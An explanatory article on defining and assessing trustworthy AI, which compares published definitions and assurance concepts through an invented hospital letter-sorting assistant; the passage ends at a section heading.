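# Trustworthy AI defined as desired outcomes without unforeseen undesirable implications

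## The two parts of the definition and the terms it needs

Trustworthy AI commonly means AI systems that merit the reliance people place on them. Writers on AI assurance, the work of gathering and presenting evidence that a system is fit to rely on, often define it by two conditions: the system produces the outcomes people want, and it does not also cause harm that nobody foresaw. For example, the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) hopes in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) for systems that "bring the benefits we want without causing unexpected harm".

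In an invented example, a hospital group receives 40,000 referral letters a year from family doctors. Of these, 2%, or 800, concern patients who need to see a specialist urgently. Staff take five days to sort the letters and mistakenly put 10% of the urgent ones, or 80 a year, in the ordinary pile. The group plans to hand the sorting to an AI assistant that should take one day and miss at most 5% of the urgent letters, or 40 a year. Its managers first want to know what would justify calling the assistant trustworthy.

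Under the two-part definition, both of these must hold:

- The desired outcomes occur. A desired outcome is a change in the world that named stakeholders want from the system. A stakeholder is anyone who uses the system, answers for it or feels its effects.
- No undesirable implication occurs that was unforeseen. An undesirable implication is an effect of building or using the system that some stakeholder has reason to object to, whether or not the system malfunctioned. It is unforeseen if those responsible had not identified it before a stated date, usually the date of release.

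Either condition can fail while the other holds. Suppose the invented assistant misses only 40 urgent letters in its first year, and urgent patients as a whole reach a specialist sooner. The hospital has the outcome it wanted. But nearly all 40 letters come from one clinic, whose patients mostly speak another language and whose letters reach the hospital in translation. Those patients have good reason to object, and if nobody foresaw this effect before release, the assistant does not meet the definition. Now suppose instead that the assistant takes five days, misses 80 letters and changes nothing else. It has no unforeseen undesirable effects, but it fails the condition on outcomes because nobody benefits. Without that condition, a system that nobody ever switched on would meet the definition, since it would cause no unforeseen effects in use.

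The date matters because if the managers had recorded translated letters as a likely weak spot before release, the assistant would not have breached the condition on unforeseen effects, even though the same 40 patients would have waited just as long. Whether the managers should have thought of it is a separate question of what was reasonably foreseeable, meaning what a competent and diligent party should have identified.

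### Wanted and unwanted, known and unknown

Two distinctions help show what the definition rules out. In *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a presentation on AI assurance for the risk-management company DNV, Andreas Hafver (2025) explains the purpose of assurance by saying that any activity has both known and unknown consequences, and both wanted and unwanted ones. Combining the distinctions gives four cells, filled here with examples from the invented hospital.

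| | Known before release | Unknown before release |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Urgent patients reach a specialist sooner, because sorting takes one day instead of five and at most 40 urgent letters a year go astray instead of 80 | The sorted letters reveal that some family doctors leave out test results, and the hospital can now ask for them |
| Unwanted | Up to 40 urgent letters a year still end up in the ordinary pile | Nearly all the missed letters come from the clinic that sends translations (the definition forbids this cell) |

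The condition on outcomes requires the benefits at top left to occur. An unforeseen benefit, at top right, does not count against the assistant, though the managers could hardly have given it as a reason for release. Taken literally, the condition on unforeseen effects allows any drawback, however serious, that someone identified in time. An assistant that leaked patients' records would not breach it if the managers had predicted the leak. The managers therefore also need an acceptance threshold, a level of risk or error, set in advance, above which nobody may use the system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, includes such a limit in its wording by ruling out "unacceptable risks", whether or not anyone foresaw them.

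A consequence moves from the right-hand column of the table to the left as soon as someone finds it, and an undesirable one found before release leaves the forbidden cell. Its row depends on whose wishes count, since one-day sorting is a gain for patients and perhaps a loss for the clerks who used to do the work. Hafver lists two ways in which assurance helps people manage risk: identifying stakeholders' interests, which settles the row, and gathering knowledge to reduce uncertainty, which settles the column.

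### Trust and what merits it

On release day, the managers have to decide whether to rely on the assistant, even though they cannot inspect an effect that nobody has identified. Ordinary talk of "trust" mixes up trust and trustworthiness. The philosopher Carolyn McLeod, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. A survey of how the hospital's staff feel about the assistant would measure their trust, but it would not establish whether the assistant is trustworthy.

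Mismatches in both directions cause harm. If staff stopped double-checking an assistant that missed more letters than it should, that would be what CDEI calls misplaced trust, and patients would be harmed. If they refused to use an assistant that performed as planned, their mistrust would be unjustified, and the hospital would keep missing at least 40 more urgent letters a year than it needed to.

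McLeod also distinguishes justified trust from well-grounded trust. Trust is justified when it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the person or thing trusted is trustworthy. Managers who tested an assistant carefully may have justified trust in it even if it later turns out to overlook translated letters. CDEI uses "justified trust" for cases where people trust a system that merits their trust, which is closer to McLeod's well-grounded trust. This difference matters when reading an assurance report, because evidence can make trust rational without making the system trustworthy.

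Most philosophers would say that trust is more than reliance. We can be betrayed by a friend we trust, but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks, so on this view it may be odd to speak of trusting a letter-sorting program. The two-part definition does not depend on whether this view is right, because it concerns effects, not motives, and uses "trustworthy" to mean little more than "meriting reliance".

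### Model and system, output and outcome

We still need to specify what the hospital would be relying on. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) distinguishes AI models, which learn patterns from training data, from AI systems, the products and tools that use those models. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. Both are used within an operational context, the organisation in which people make decisions and outcomes occur.

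In the invented hospital, the model reads the text of a letter and scores its urgency. The assistant is a system that includes the model, the software that scans the letters, the score above which a letter counts as urgent, and the screen that shows clerks the result. It may also include the clerks themselves. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, 2025), an international standard on the vocabulary of assurance, defines a complete system as including the personnel it needs to operate. Under that definition, the clerks who act on the assistant's marks would be part of the system.

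A good model can be part of a poor system. If the scanner drops the second page of long letters, the model never receives the sentence that makes a letter urgent, and testing the model on complete letters would not reveal the fault. Hafver distinguishes testing the AI from testing the system that contains it. DNV takes a firmer position in its recommended practice on the subject, as summarised in Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, that how the characteristics of an AI component affect stakeholders "can only be understood at the system level". DNV's 2026 position paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, traces risks to the AI component itself and to interactions between the technology, its operation, its context and its governance.

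An output is what the system produces, such as the mark "urgent" on a letter. An outcome is what changes in the world as a result, such as a patient seeing a specialist in time. If the specialists have no free appointments, no patient will see one sooner, even if the assistant marks every urgent letter correctly within a day. The target of at most 40 missed letters is a count of outputs, so the managers need another reason to believe that fewer missed letters will shorten waits.

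Claims about a system also have limits. The system's intended use is the purpose, users and conditions that the provider names for it. Here, the intended use is for trained clerks to sort family doctors' letters by urgency, so specialists choosing a treatment would be outside it. The system's operating conditions are the inputs, users and settings for which a particular claim should hold. For example, the hospital might claim a miss rate of at most 5% for typed letters only, which would not cover handwritten ones.

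### Harm, hazard and risk

Assurance work requires a clear distinction between harm, hazard and risk, terms that people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that harm will occur with its severity.

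In the invented hospital, an urgent letter in the ordinary pile is a hazard. Harm occurs only if the patient's illness worsens during the wait, so the 5% miss rate is not the probability of harm. According to ISO/IEC, that probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a harmful event follows, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. A family doctor who calls after a week to ask about an appointment lowers the risk without changing the miss rate. The severity of the harm matters as much as its probability, since a delay may cause one patient some discomfort but allow another's treatable cancer to become untreatable.

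"Undesirable implication" is broader than "harm" as ISO/IEC define it. Patients at the clinic whose letters are translated could fairly object that nearly all of the errors affect them, even in a year when none of them is physically harmed. Kapusta and colleagues widen "harm" to cover undesirable effects on society and on the success of a mission. ISO/IEC/IEEE instead introduce the term "adverse consequence", which covers injury, loss of assets and any other loss.

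Residual risk is the risk that remains after the hospital has taken its protective measures. There is always some, and it includes the risk from hazards that nobody has identified. According to ISO/IEC, the public often understands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it properly means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. The two-part definition also covers hazards that nobody has recognised, so an assistant could be safe in ISO/IEC's sense on the day of its release and fail the definition a month later. Kapusta and colleagues hold that nobody can show a system to be entirely free of risk, and that decision-makers should weigh both the residual risks they know of and the risk that their understanding is incomplete.

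### Assurance in miniature

If nobody can prove the absence of risk, the managers need good reasons for confidence instead. ISO/IEC/IEEE define assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". That confidence always concerns a particular claim and has to rest on something others can examine. "The assistant is good" is too vague, because a claim in the standard's sense is a true-or-false statement about a defined property. It specifies limits on the property's value, the period and conditions in which those limits apply, and how much uncertainty is tolerable.

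For the invented assistant, a small piece of assurance might look like this:

- Claim: during the first year after release, the assistant will miss at most 5% of the urgent letters among typed letters from family doctors, with a stated level of confidence.
- Evidence: in a test on past letters, whose urgency senior doctors had judged beforehand, the assistant missed few enough urgent ones to support that figure at that level of confidence.
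- Argument: the past letters resemble those that will arrive next year, the senior doctors judged them correctly, and the hospital will run the same version that it tested, so the result carries over.

An assurance claim is a statement about the system that evidence should support, and an assurance case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that the claim is true. Most of the weaknesses in the miniature lie in the argument. ISO/IEC/IEEE call an argument valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. If family doctors switched to a new letter template in the spring, the argument would still be valid but no longer sound, because the new letters would not resemble the ones in the test, even though the test report would be unchanged.

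None of this improves the assistant's sorting. A larger test may leave the estimated miss rate unchanged and only make the managers more certain of it. ISO/IEC/IEEE still count that as a gain because it gives the managers a better basis for a decision. The standard also distinguishes confidence that a system as specified meets real-world needs from confidence that the system, as built and operated, meets its specification. The two-part definition requires both kinds of confidence. If the hospital forgot translated letters when it wrote the specification, an assistant that met the specification in full could still fail the clinic's patients.

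The condition on unforeseen effects does not fit this scheme well. The hospital can measure a miss rate and compare it with a limit, but nobody can define "effects that no one has thought of" precisely enough to measure them. The evidence must instead show who searched for such effects, where and how hard they looked, and what they found. A thorough search can justify confidence, but it does not directly show that no such effects exist.

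### Standards, guidance and law

The documents that supply such definitions differ in how binding they are. An organisation may choose whether to follow a voluntary standard such as 15026-1, which records an agreement among experts, or a company's recommended practice, unless a contract or a law obliges it to. DNV warns that its own recommended practice gives no legal advice on compliance. Official guidance sets out what a public authority advises or how a regulator reads the rules. Departing from it does not by itself break the law, though the regulator may well ask why. A law binds the organisations within its scope whether or not they agree with it. The UK government reminds organisations that process data that they must comply with the UK GDPR, the country's data protection law. If the invented hospital group were British, it would have to protect the patient data in its 40,000 letters,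 however it chose to define trustworthiness.

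## Choosing among the published definitions

The invented hospital's managers could adopt a two-part definition, but a supplier or regulator may bring a different one. Published definitions of trustworthiness fall into three groups. Two-part definitions require a system to do what people want and either nothing else or nothing harmful. Expectation definitions require it to meet people's expectations in a way that someone can check. Property lists name qualities a trustworthy system should have, such as safety and privacy. The same test results can meet one definition and fail another, so the managers need to settle the wording before testing starts.

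### Two-part definitions

Both parts of the definition already appeared in *Trust in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 1999), a report for the US National Research Council on networked information systems such as the telephone network and the internet. According to the report, a trustworthy system of this kind "does what is required", despite disruption, human error and hostile attack, and "does not do other things".

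A function that nobody asked for would breach the second clause even if it were harmless and the builders knew about it, because the clause mentions neither harm nor foresight. But the clause covers only what the system does, not the consequences. If the invented assistant sorted every letter correctly and the clerks who used to sort them lost their jobs, it would still satisfy the clause, because it would have done nothing beyond what the hospital required.

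Schneider did not expect builders to meet this standard by foresight alone. *Trust in Cyberspace* describes it as technically and economically unfeasible for them to anticipate every problem a system will face over its lifetime. The report's glossary also contains a different definition, assurance that a system "will perform as expected", which InterPARES Trust reproduces in its collection of definitions as *Schneider 1999*. A hospital's requirements can differ from its patients' expectations, so anyone who cites the report should say which definition they mean.

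In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) gave two definitions of dependability, whose goals they considered essentially the same as those of trustworthiness. Under the first, a dependable system can deliver service that people can justifiably trust, which makes the grounds for trust part of the definition. Under the second, it can avoid service failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", which gives an assessor something to measure against. Neither has a separate clause on side effects, but they also count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that described its function inadequately. This would include the earlier case of a specification that overlooked translated letters.

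CDEI's wording about benefits "without causing unexpected harm", quoted earlier, comes from a passage on why trustworthiness matters. When CDEI explain the term itself, they say only that something trustworthy deserves people's trust. Treating the remark about unexpected harm as an official definition gives it more weight than its place in the text supports. It is still the closest of these wordings to "desired outcomes without unforeseen undesirable implications". None of the four works defines trustworthiness in exactly those words, so an assessor who finds the phrase in a contract will have to agree its meaning with the parties.

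*Trustworthy AI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of technical methods, has the most demanding wording. It defines trustworthy AI as systems that solve problems like a human and bring people benefits and convenience "with no threat or risk of harm". The invented assistant could not meet this definition, because even if it met its target it would leave up to 40 urgent letters a year in the ordinary pile. The present staff could not meet it either, because they leave 80. An organisation that copied this definition into a contract would be promising something that no evidence could establish. Elsewhere, the survey refers to minimising potential risks and harm, which is more achievable.

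### Expectation definitions

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". This definition appears in their technical report *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (TR 24028, 2020). Their *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (TS 5723, 2022) uses the same words for information technology in general.

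The definition came from an attempt to find common ground among standards committees. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the two bodies' joint committee for information technology, an advisory group held seven online meetings between December 2018 and September 2019, and a two-day meeting in person. The group twice called for contributions to an inventory of work on trustworthiness, sorted what it received and combined the common elements into a single definition. It recommended that all the joint committee's subgroups use the resulting terminology as guidance, and a permanent working group took over from it. The definition has to suit every kind of information technology, which may explain why it leaves so much open.

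The definition's content depends on who the stakeholders are. The 2020 ISO/IEC overview defines them as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes they are. The hypothetical hospital's patients are therefore stakeholders, even though they never use the assistant and did not sign the contract for it. Their expectations count even if the managers never thought to ask about them.

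The notes to the definition add that different characteristics matter in different settings. The 2020 overview lists twelve examples, including reliability, privacy, safety and transparency. The 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary adds accuracy, controllability and robustness. Neither list includes fairness, although both are only illustrative. An assessor who used the examples as a checklist could overlook errors concentrated at one clinic, even though the patients there are stakeholders whose expectations count.

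"Verifiable" is the most useful part of the definition for an assessor. According to a note in the 2022 vocabulary, it includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence. In the 2020 overview, verification means using such evidence to confirm that a system fulfils specified requirements. An expectation must therefore be turned into a requirement before anyone can verify it in this sense. For example, "I expect my letter to be read properly" could become a maximum miss rate for letters from each clinic. The definition does not set that maximum, and the 2020 overview expressly leaves levels of trustworthiness outside its scope.

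Both published texts remain in force, but work on their successors and companions continues. The catalogue entry for the vocabulary, ISO/IEC (2022), lists its periodic review as closed but does not yet record a decision to confirm, revise or withdraw it. A further ISO/IEC standard, *Information technology — Trustworthiness — Overview and concepts*, numbered 31303, was still a committee draft in June 2026. By October, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, it had reached the stage at which national standards bodies vote on it as a draft international standard. A new ISO/IEC account of trustworthiness will probably appear during the term of any long contract signed now.

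### Lists of properties

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (2019), in *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, described trustworthy AI as having three components: it is lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines concentrate on the last two and translate them into seven requirements:

- human control over the system, and respect for people's own decisions
- safety, security and reliability
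- protection of privacy and sound management of data
- openness about how the system works and what it can do
- fair treatment of different groups of people
- benefit to society and the environment
- clear responsibility for the system and its results

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023): validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful biases. The list overlaps heavily with the European one but has no separate heading for society and the environment. NIST covers harm to both as part of risk.

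The home page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and lists version 1.0 as under revision. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It is unclear whether the revision will alter the characteristic of fairness. Naming version 1.0 in a contract avoids the risk that a reference to "the NIST framework" could require different checks next year from those the parties had in mind.

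Lists may also use similar headings to mean different things. Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Assurance Landscape*, identified about 50 documents on AI assurance for MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. They found many cases where definitions were missing, or conflicted with each other or with established usage. They separated concepts that some frameworks had combined, such as security and resilience, and merged others that differed only in name. The result still had 11 categories and 66 specific needs, and "transparent" appeared under several categories. Two suppliers could both call a system transparent, one meaning that an auditor can inspect its records and the other that a patient can understand its decisions.

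Some writers use "responsible AI" almost interchangeably with "trustworthy AI". Liu and colleagues distinguish the two because frameworks for responsible AI also contain principles for the people who use and govern AI, whereas their own account of trustworthy AI concentrates on the technology. By this distinction, the assistant's miss rate concerns trustworthiness, while the managers' decision to retrain the clerks concerns responsibility. The distinction is hard to maintain when the system under assessment includes its staff, as it may in the hospital.

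### What the definitions settle

The differences that matter to an assessor are who sets the standard, which unwanted effects count, how much of them is tolerable, and what evidence is needed. The parties have to fill in many of the entries in the table below themselves.

| Definition | Who sets the standard | Unwanted effects that count | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider, main definition | Whoever writes the requirements | Anything the system does beyond them, harmful or not | None allowed | Not specified |
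| Avizienis and colleagues, on failures | Whoever decides what is acceptable | Failures of service | An acceptable frequency and severity, for the parties to set | Not specified here; their other definition requires trust to be justified |
| CDEI, on unexpected harm | An unspecified "we" | Harm that was unexpected | Not specified | Not specified in the phrase itself |
| Liu and colleagues | The definition itself | Any harm to people, or risk of it | Zero | Not specified |
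| ISO/IEC | Stakeholders | Any effect that breaches an expectation | Not specified | Objective evidence |
| EU expert group | The law, ethical principles and seven requirements | Breaches of any of these, including effects on society and the environment | No general figure | Answers to an assessment list, adapted to the use |
| NIST | The organisation that applies the framework | Harm to people, organisations, society or the environment | For the organisation to set | Measurements suited to the context |

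Whether people anticipated an effect matters only under the wording on unexpected harm. The other definitions would count a predicted leak of patient records if it breached a requirement, an expectation or a listed property. Kapusta and colleagues' ban on unacceptable risks would also count it.

### One assistant, three assessments

Suppose an assessor makes four findings about the invented assistant. It misses 40 of the 800 urgent letters, as planned, but nearly all 40 come from the clinic that sends translations. It sends copies of the letters to its supplier, who uses them to improve the product. It marks letters as urgent or ordinary without giving a reason. Because specialists have no free appointments, urgent patients wait as long as before. The managers' written requirements include only one-day sorting and the 5% limit on missed letters.

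Under Schneider's main definition, the assessor compares the assistant's behaviour with those requirements. Sorting takes one day and the miss rate is 5%, so the assistant does what is required. But it also sends copies to the supplier, which nobody required, so it fails. The assessor has no reason to break the misses down by clinic, because a pattern in the errors is hardly one of the "other things" that a system does. The assessor would also not examine the lack of reasons or the unchanged waits.

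An assessor using the ISO/IEC definition must first find out what stakeholders expect. Patients may expect the hospital to treat every clinic's letters with equal care, keep the letters confidential and arrange urgent appointments sooner. Clerks may expect a reason they can check. All four findings could then count against the assistant. But if the assessor consults only the managers, the expectations may be no broader than the written requirements. Patients used to poor service may also expect little, and a system can meet low expectations while treating people badly. People are also unlikely to have specific expectations about an effect that nobody has imagined.

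An assessor using NIST's list would notice the clinic when checking fairness, the copied letters when checking privacy, and the missing reasons when checking explainability. The unchanged waits are easier to overlook because none of the seven characteristics concerns how long patients wait. The assessor could raise them under validity, but only if they regarded earlier appointments, and not just sorting, as part of the assistant's intended use.

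CDEI's phrase would give another result. The unchanged waits would count, because the hospital did not get the benefit it wanted. The pattern at the clinic would count if it was unexpected and harmed patients. The copies might not count if the managers knew about them when they signed the contract.

### The two-part wording in practice

Engineers appear to find two-part wording natural. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. The interviewees worked in fields including telecoms, defence, cars, banking, government and business software, and used generative AI to develop software or in their products.

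Three research teams, based in Sweden, Italy and the United States, worked from the same set of questions but let the conversations vary. They recorded nearly 20 hours of interviews and used language models to help summarise them, keeping the transcripts as the authoritative record. They compared the interviews and grouped recurring themes. Interviews after the first ten refined the main themes but added no new ones.

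Bosch and colleagues derived a common definition from the interviewees' answers. A trustworthy system does what it is supposed to do, does so consistently, and "does nothing it is not supposed to do". One interviewee, an architect of defence surveillance systems, gave the example of a system that also communicates with "some secret server". The definition is very close to Schneider's, which was written 27 years earlier for a different technology.

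The agreement was probably looser than the summary suggests. An interviewee in payments named privacy, correctness, compliance and reliability, which is closer to a list of properties. One in banking wanted a process that performs as planned and that others can audit and trace. A third said he did not trust AI at all and relied on human validation and other external checks. The researchers chose interviewees for variety, not to represent the industry. They acknowledge that they heard less from legal, compliance and operations staff than from technical staff.

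Fairness, bias and effects on society did not emerge as primary concerns in the interviews, and Bosch and colleagues left them out of their model. If the hospital's managers apply the two-part wording by asking only engineers what the assistant is "not supposed to do", the answers may well include secret servers but leave out patients whose letters arrive in translation.

#### Four ways of establishing trust

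Although they broadly agreed on what trustworthiness means, the interviewees differed on how to establish it. Bosch and colleagues distinguish four approaches, which organisations often combine:

- Operational trust comes from measuring results in use. A developer of crew-planning software for airlines stressed the need to keep measuring outcomes, as his company had done with earlier optimisation software. The invented hospital would count missed letters after release. The approach works badly when feedback is slow, and a patient in the wrong pile may not complain for weeks.
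- Engineering trust comes from staged tests, quality checks and risk analysis. A consultant on underwater vehicles described dividing a customer's wish for one-button operation into some 250 parts. When engineers extended one vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled test cycle, the $5 million machine went off course in a test and triggered its fail-safe. The hospital would likewise repeat its tests before letting the assistant sort handwritten letters.
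- Statistical trust comes from accepting variation within limits and watching for drift. The hospital's 5% limit is an example, if the managers continue to check it after release.
- Containment-based trust comes from treating the AI model as untrustworthy and building protections around it. The head of a government digital platform had personal data masked so that the language model never saw it. The hospital could remove patients' names before letters reached the model.

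These approaches produce different evidence for the same definition. A hospital that relies on containment can show that the model never received a patient's name, but not how many urgent letters the model misses. Counting missed letters each month measures that, but doesn't show whether the model received any names.

#### Systems that are right most of the time

The two-part definition is hard to apply to systems whose outputs vary. Generative models usually select each output from a range of likely ones, so the same question can get different answers. The defence architect had originally asked for predictability, meaning that a small change in input should produce a small change in output, and repeating a question should not produce something completely different. When pressed on whether generative AI could meet that standard, he said that success could no longer be "on or off" and that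 its definition needed some flexibility. He also said that his customers struggle to define an acceptable range.

The crew-planning developer described a related difficulty, the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which users may know that most outputs are right but not which ones are wrong. The invented assistant would have this problem even if it always gave the same letter the same mark. If it raised no false alarms and missed 40 urgent letters, the ordinary pile would contain 39,240 letters, about one in 980 of them urgent. Staff could find all 40 only by rereading the pile, the work the assistant was supposed to save.

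One solution is to write the error rate into the requirement, so that the assistant is supposed to recognise at least 95% of urgent letters. It can then miss 40 and still do what it is supposed to do. But a patient whose letter is among the 40 could fairly say that the assistant was not supposed to miss it. The managers have to decide whether "nothing it is not supposed to do" applies to each letter or to the year as a whole. If it applies to each letter, realistic assistants are unlikely to qualify. If it applies to the year, the managers need a separate limit for errors that fall on one group.

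Specifying an error rate makes a definition more precise, but a very low rate creates a further problem, because there may be no way to show that a system meets it. An architect of driver-assistance systems told Bosch and colleagues that his target was 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. He thought the field did not yet have the tools or methods to build an assurance case for such systems.

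### Conflicting definitions of autonomy

Definitions of trustworthiness rely on other technical terms, and even documents from the same standards bodies may define these differently. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working page for people who write AI standards, sets out such definitions side by side. For "autonomy" it gives three:

- In the 2020 overview of trustworthiness, an autonomous system is one "governed by its own rules as the result of self-learning". A note adds that such systems are not subject to external control or oversight.
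- In a 2020 report on testing AI-based systems, TR 29119-11, autonomy is the ability to work for sustained periods without human intervention.
- In a 2022 standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, an autonomous system can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight.

Suppose the invented assistant sorts letters all night while no clerk is on duty. It is autonomous under the definition for testing, but not under the 2022 standard, because it cannot decide to do anything else. Under the 2020 overview the answer is unclear, because the assistant learned its rules from data but the hospital still controls and oversees it. A contract clause banning "autonomous operation" could therefore forbid the night shift or have no effect on it, depending on which document the parties had in mind.

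The legend to the matrix marks the two 2020 definitions as early working versions, now deprecated, so the 2022 wording is the natural choice. But the 2020 overview is still on sale with its old definition, and a supplier could quote it in good faith. Ethical guidelines also use "autonomy" in another sense, as in the principle of "respect for human autonomy" that Liu and colleagues cite from the EU guidelines, which concerns people's freedom rather than the machine's.

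The term "robustness" can mislead in a similar way. The 2022 terminology standard defines it as maintaining performance under "any circumstances", whereas ISO/IEC's 2022 vocabulary changes this to "a variety of circumstances". A supplier could demonstrate robustness in the weaker sense by testing the assistant on several kinds of letter, but no set of tests could cover "any circumstances". ISO/IEC JTC 1 report that in 2026 the joint committee's working group on trustworthiness decided to set up a subgroup to look for possible gaps in its own vocabulary.

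### Hidden trade-offs and vague outcomes

Bosch and colleagues criticise the literature on trustworthy AI for presenting properties as goals that a system should satisfy all at once. In practice, they argue, organisations achieve each property only partly and have to balance one against another. For example, Liu and colleagues report in a survey that some defences against maliciously altered inputs make it easier for an attacker to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, so making a system more robust can reduce privacy. Elsewhere in the survey, they describe the properties of trustworthy AI as complementing and reinforcing one another, so even authors who know about the conflicts can make the properties sound more compatible than they are.

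The invented hospital also faces a conflict between fairness and privacy. If it recorded every patient's language, it could check whether translated letters account for most of the errors, but it would have to hold more personal data. A form with one box for fairness and another for privacy could have both boxes ticked without showing the compromise between them.

The EU expert group advised organisations to acknowledge and document trade-offs, and not to proceed with a system in its proposed form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. NIST also recognises that trade-offs are common and depend on context. But their lists contain no rule for deciding how much privacy to give up for how much fairness.

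Outcome definitions do not supply such a rule either. If the hospital lowered the score at which the assistant marks a letter as urgent, the assistant would miss fewer urgent letters and raise more false alarms. Urgent patients would benefit, which is the desired outcome, but the false alarms would take appointments from other patients, which is the undesirable implication. However, an outcome definition describes both effects in terms of what happens to patients, which makes them easier to compare than "accuracy" and "usability".

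The main objection to outcome definitions is that nobody can audit them. CDEI cite five conditions for auditable rules from ForHumanity, an organisation that develops audits of AI. The rules should be binary, so that a system either complies or does not; measurable and unambiguous; iterated and open source; driven by consensus; and implementable. "No unexpected harm" fails the first two, because an auditor would need to know whose expectations matter, at what point in time, and what counts as harm.

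Much of this can be fixed. If the hospital keeps a dated register of the effects it has identified, an auditor can check whether an effect that comes to light later was listed, and so whether it was unforeseen. But no wording of the definition can guarantee that the register is complete.

Property lists need similar repairs. Someone has to decide how much the miss rate may differ between clinics before "fair" can be a yes-or-no judgment, and who must understand the explanation before "explainable" can be measured. The objection about vagueness therefore applies to all three families. Lists have the practical advantage of showing an auditor which subjects to look into, but they do not specify what result would be good enough.

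Auditability also has a drawback. Schneider observed that the market had responded best to qualities that buyers and producers could easily evaluate, such as reliability, and less well to security, where the dangers are hard to quantify or even describe. A hospital that chose its definition only for ease of measurement might count missed letters precisely and neglect the effects it had no figures for. CDEI accept that some open-ended risks, such as whether a particular decision is fair, call for individual judgement as well as rules.

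Together, the objections are a reason to use the families of definitions for different purposes. An outcome definition is the better basis for the hospital's claim because it identifies the benefits and harms that matter. When searching for harms, a property list is more useful, since it brings up subjects the managers might not have considered. The ISO/IEC requirement of objective evidence can apply to both.

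### Criteria for choosing

Before adopting a definition, the managers should check whether a law, regulator or contract already imposes one. The EU AI Act, for instance, uses terms based on what is reasonably foreseeable, and a private definition cannot replace them. Where the choice is open, a usable definition meets these conditions:

- It identifies whose wishes and objections count, and includes people who are affected by the system but have no part in the contract.
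- It covers serious harms that someone predicted as well as those that nobody did.
- It allows for an acceptance threshold instead of demanding no risk at all.
- It states whether the threshold applies to individual cases, to groups or only to the total.
- It concerns outcomes as well as outputs.
- It requires evidence that someone outside the project can examine.
- It gives the edition of any standard it cites and defines words such as "autonomy" within the text.

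A practical test is to give the draft definition and the same findings to two assessors who have not conferred. If they reach different verdicts, the wording leaves assessors to make a decision that the managers should have made.

For the invented hospital, a definition that meets these conditions might read: "The assistant is trustworthy for its intended use if the agreed outcomes for patients and staff occur; no undesirable implication exceeds the acceptance thresholds for individuals, for groups or in total; and every undesirable implication that appears was in the register on the release date. Independent assessors must be able to examine the evidence for each condition."

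If earlier appointments were among the agreed outcomes, the unchanged waits would breach this definition. The errors at the clinic would breach it if they exceeded the threshold for a group or were missing from the register. The copied letters would breach it if they exceeded a threshold, even if the managers had known about them from the start. The missing reasons would breach it only if explanations were among the agreed outcomes, or if someone had reason to object to the lack of explanations and the register did not include it.

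## Stating the desired outcomes so that they can be tested

The wording drafted for the invented hospital requires "the agreed outcomes for patients and staff" to occur. Nobody can test that until the managers have written down which outcomes they mean, how to measure them and what result would be good enough. They can do so in four steps:

1. List the stakeholders.
2. Ask each group what it wants from the system and what it is afraid of losing.
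3. Turn each wish into an outcome with a measure, a baseline (the value before the system arrives) and an acceptance threshold.
4. Look for conflicts between the outcomes, and record who settled each one, when and why.

The managers should finish all four before they see any test results. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose thresholds that the assistant has already met.

### Whose outcomes count

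Writing for DNV in *The role of stakeholders in fostering and maintaining trust*, Bach divides stakeholders into three groups. Primary stakeholders feel a system's results directly, as patients do when software helps to diagnose them. User stakeholders, such as doctors, work with the system. Non-user stakeholders, such as developers and regulators, build or oversee the system without working with it or directly feeling its results.

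In the invented hospital, the patients are the primary stakeholders, the clerks are users, and the managers and the supplier are non-users. The people in the project meetings are therefore mostly users and non-users, and the patients, who would suffer from a missed letter, are absent. Patients also need to be divided into groups that want different outcomes. Those with urgent letters want to see a specialist soon, those with ordinary letters don't want to lose appointments to false alarms, and those who need an interpreter want the hospital to read their letters as reliably as anyone else's.

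In practice, some people are both users of a system and affected by it. According to Bach, doctors who use a diagnostic system are not directly affected by its errors. But a clerk who uses the assistant and takes the blame for a missed letter, or loses a job to the assistant, belongs in both groups.

### From a wish to a measure

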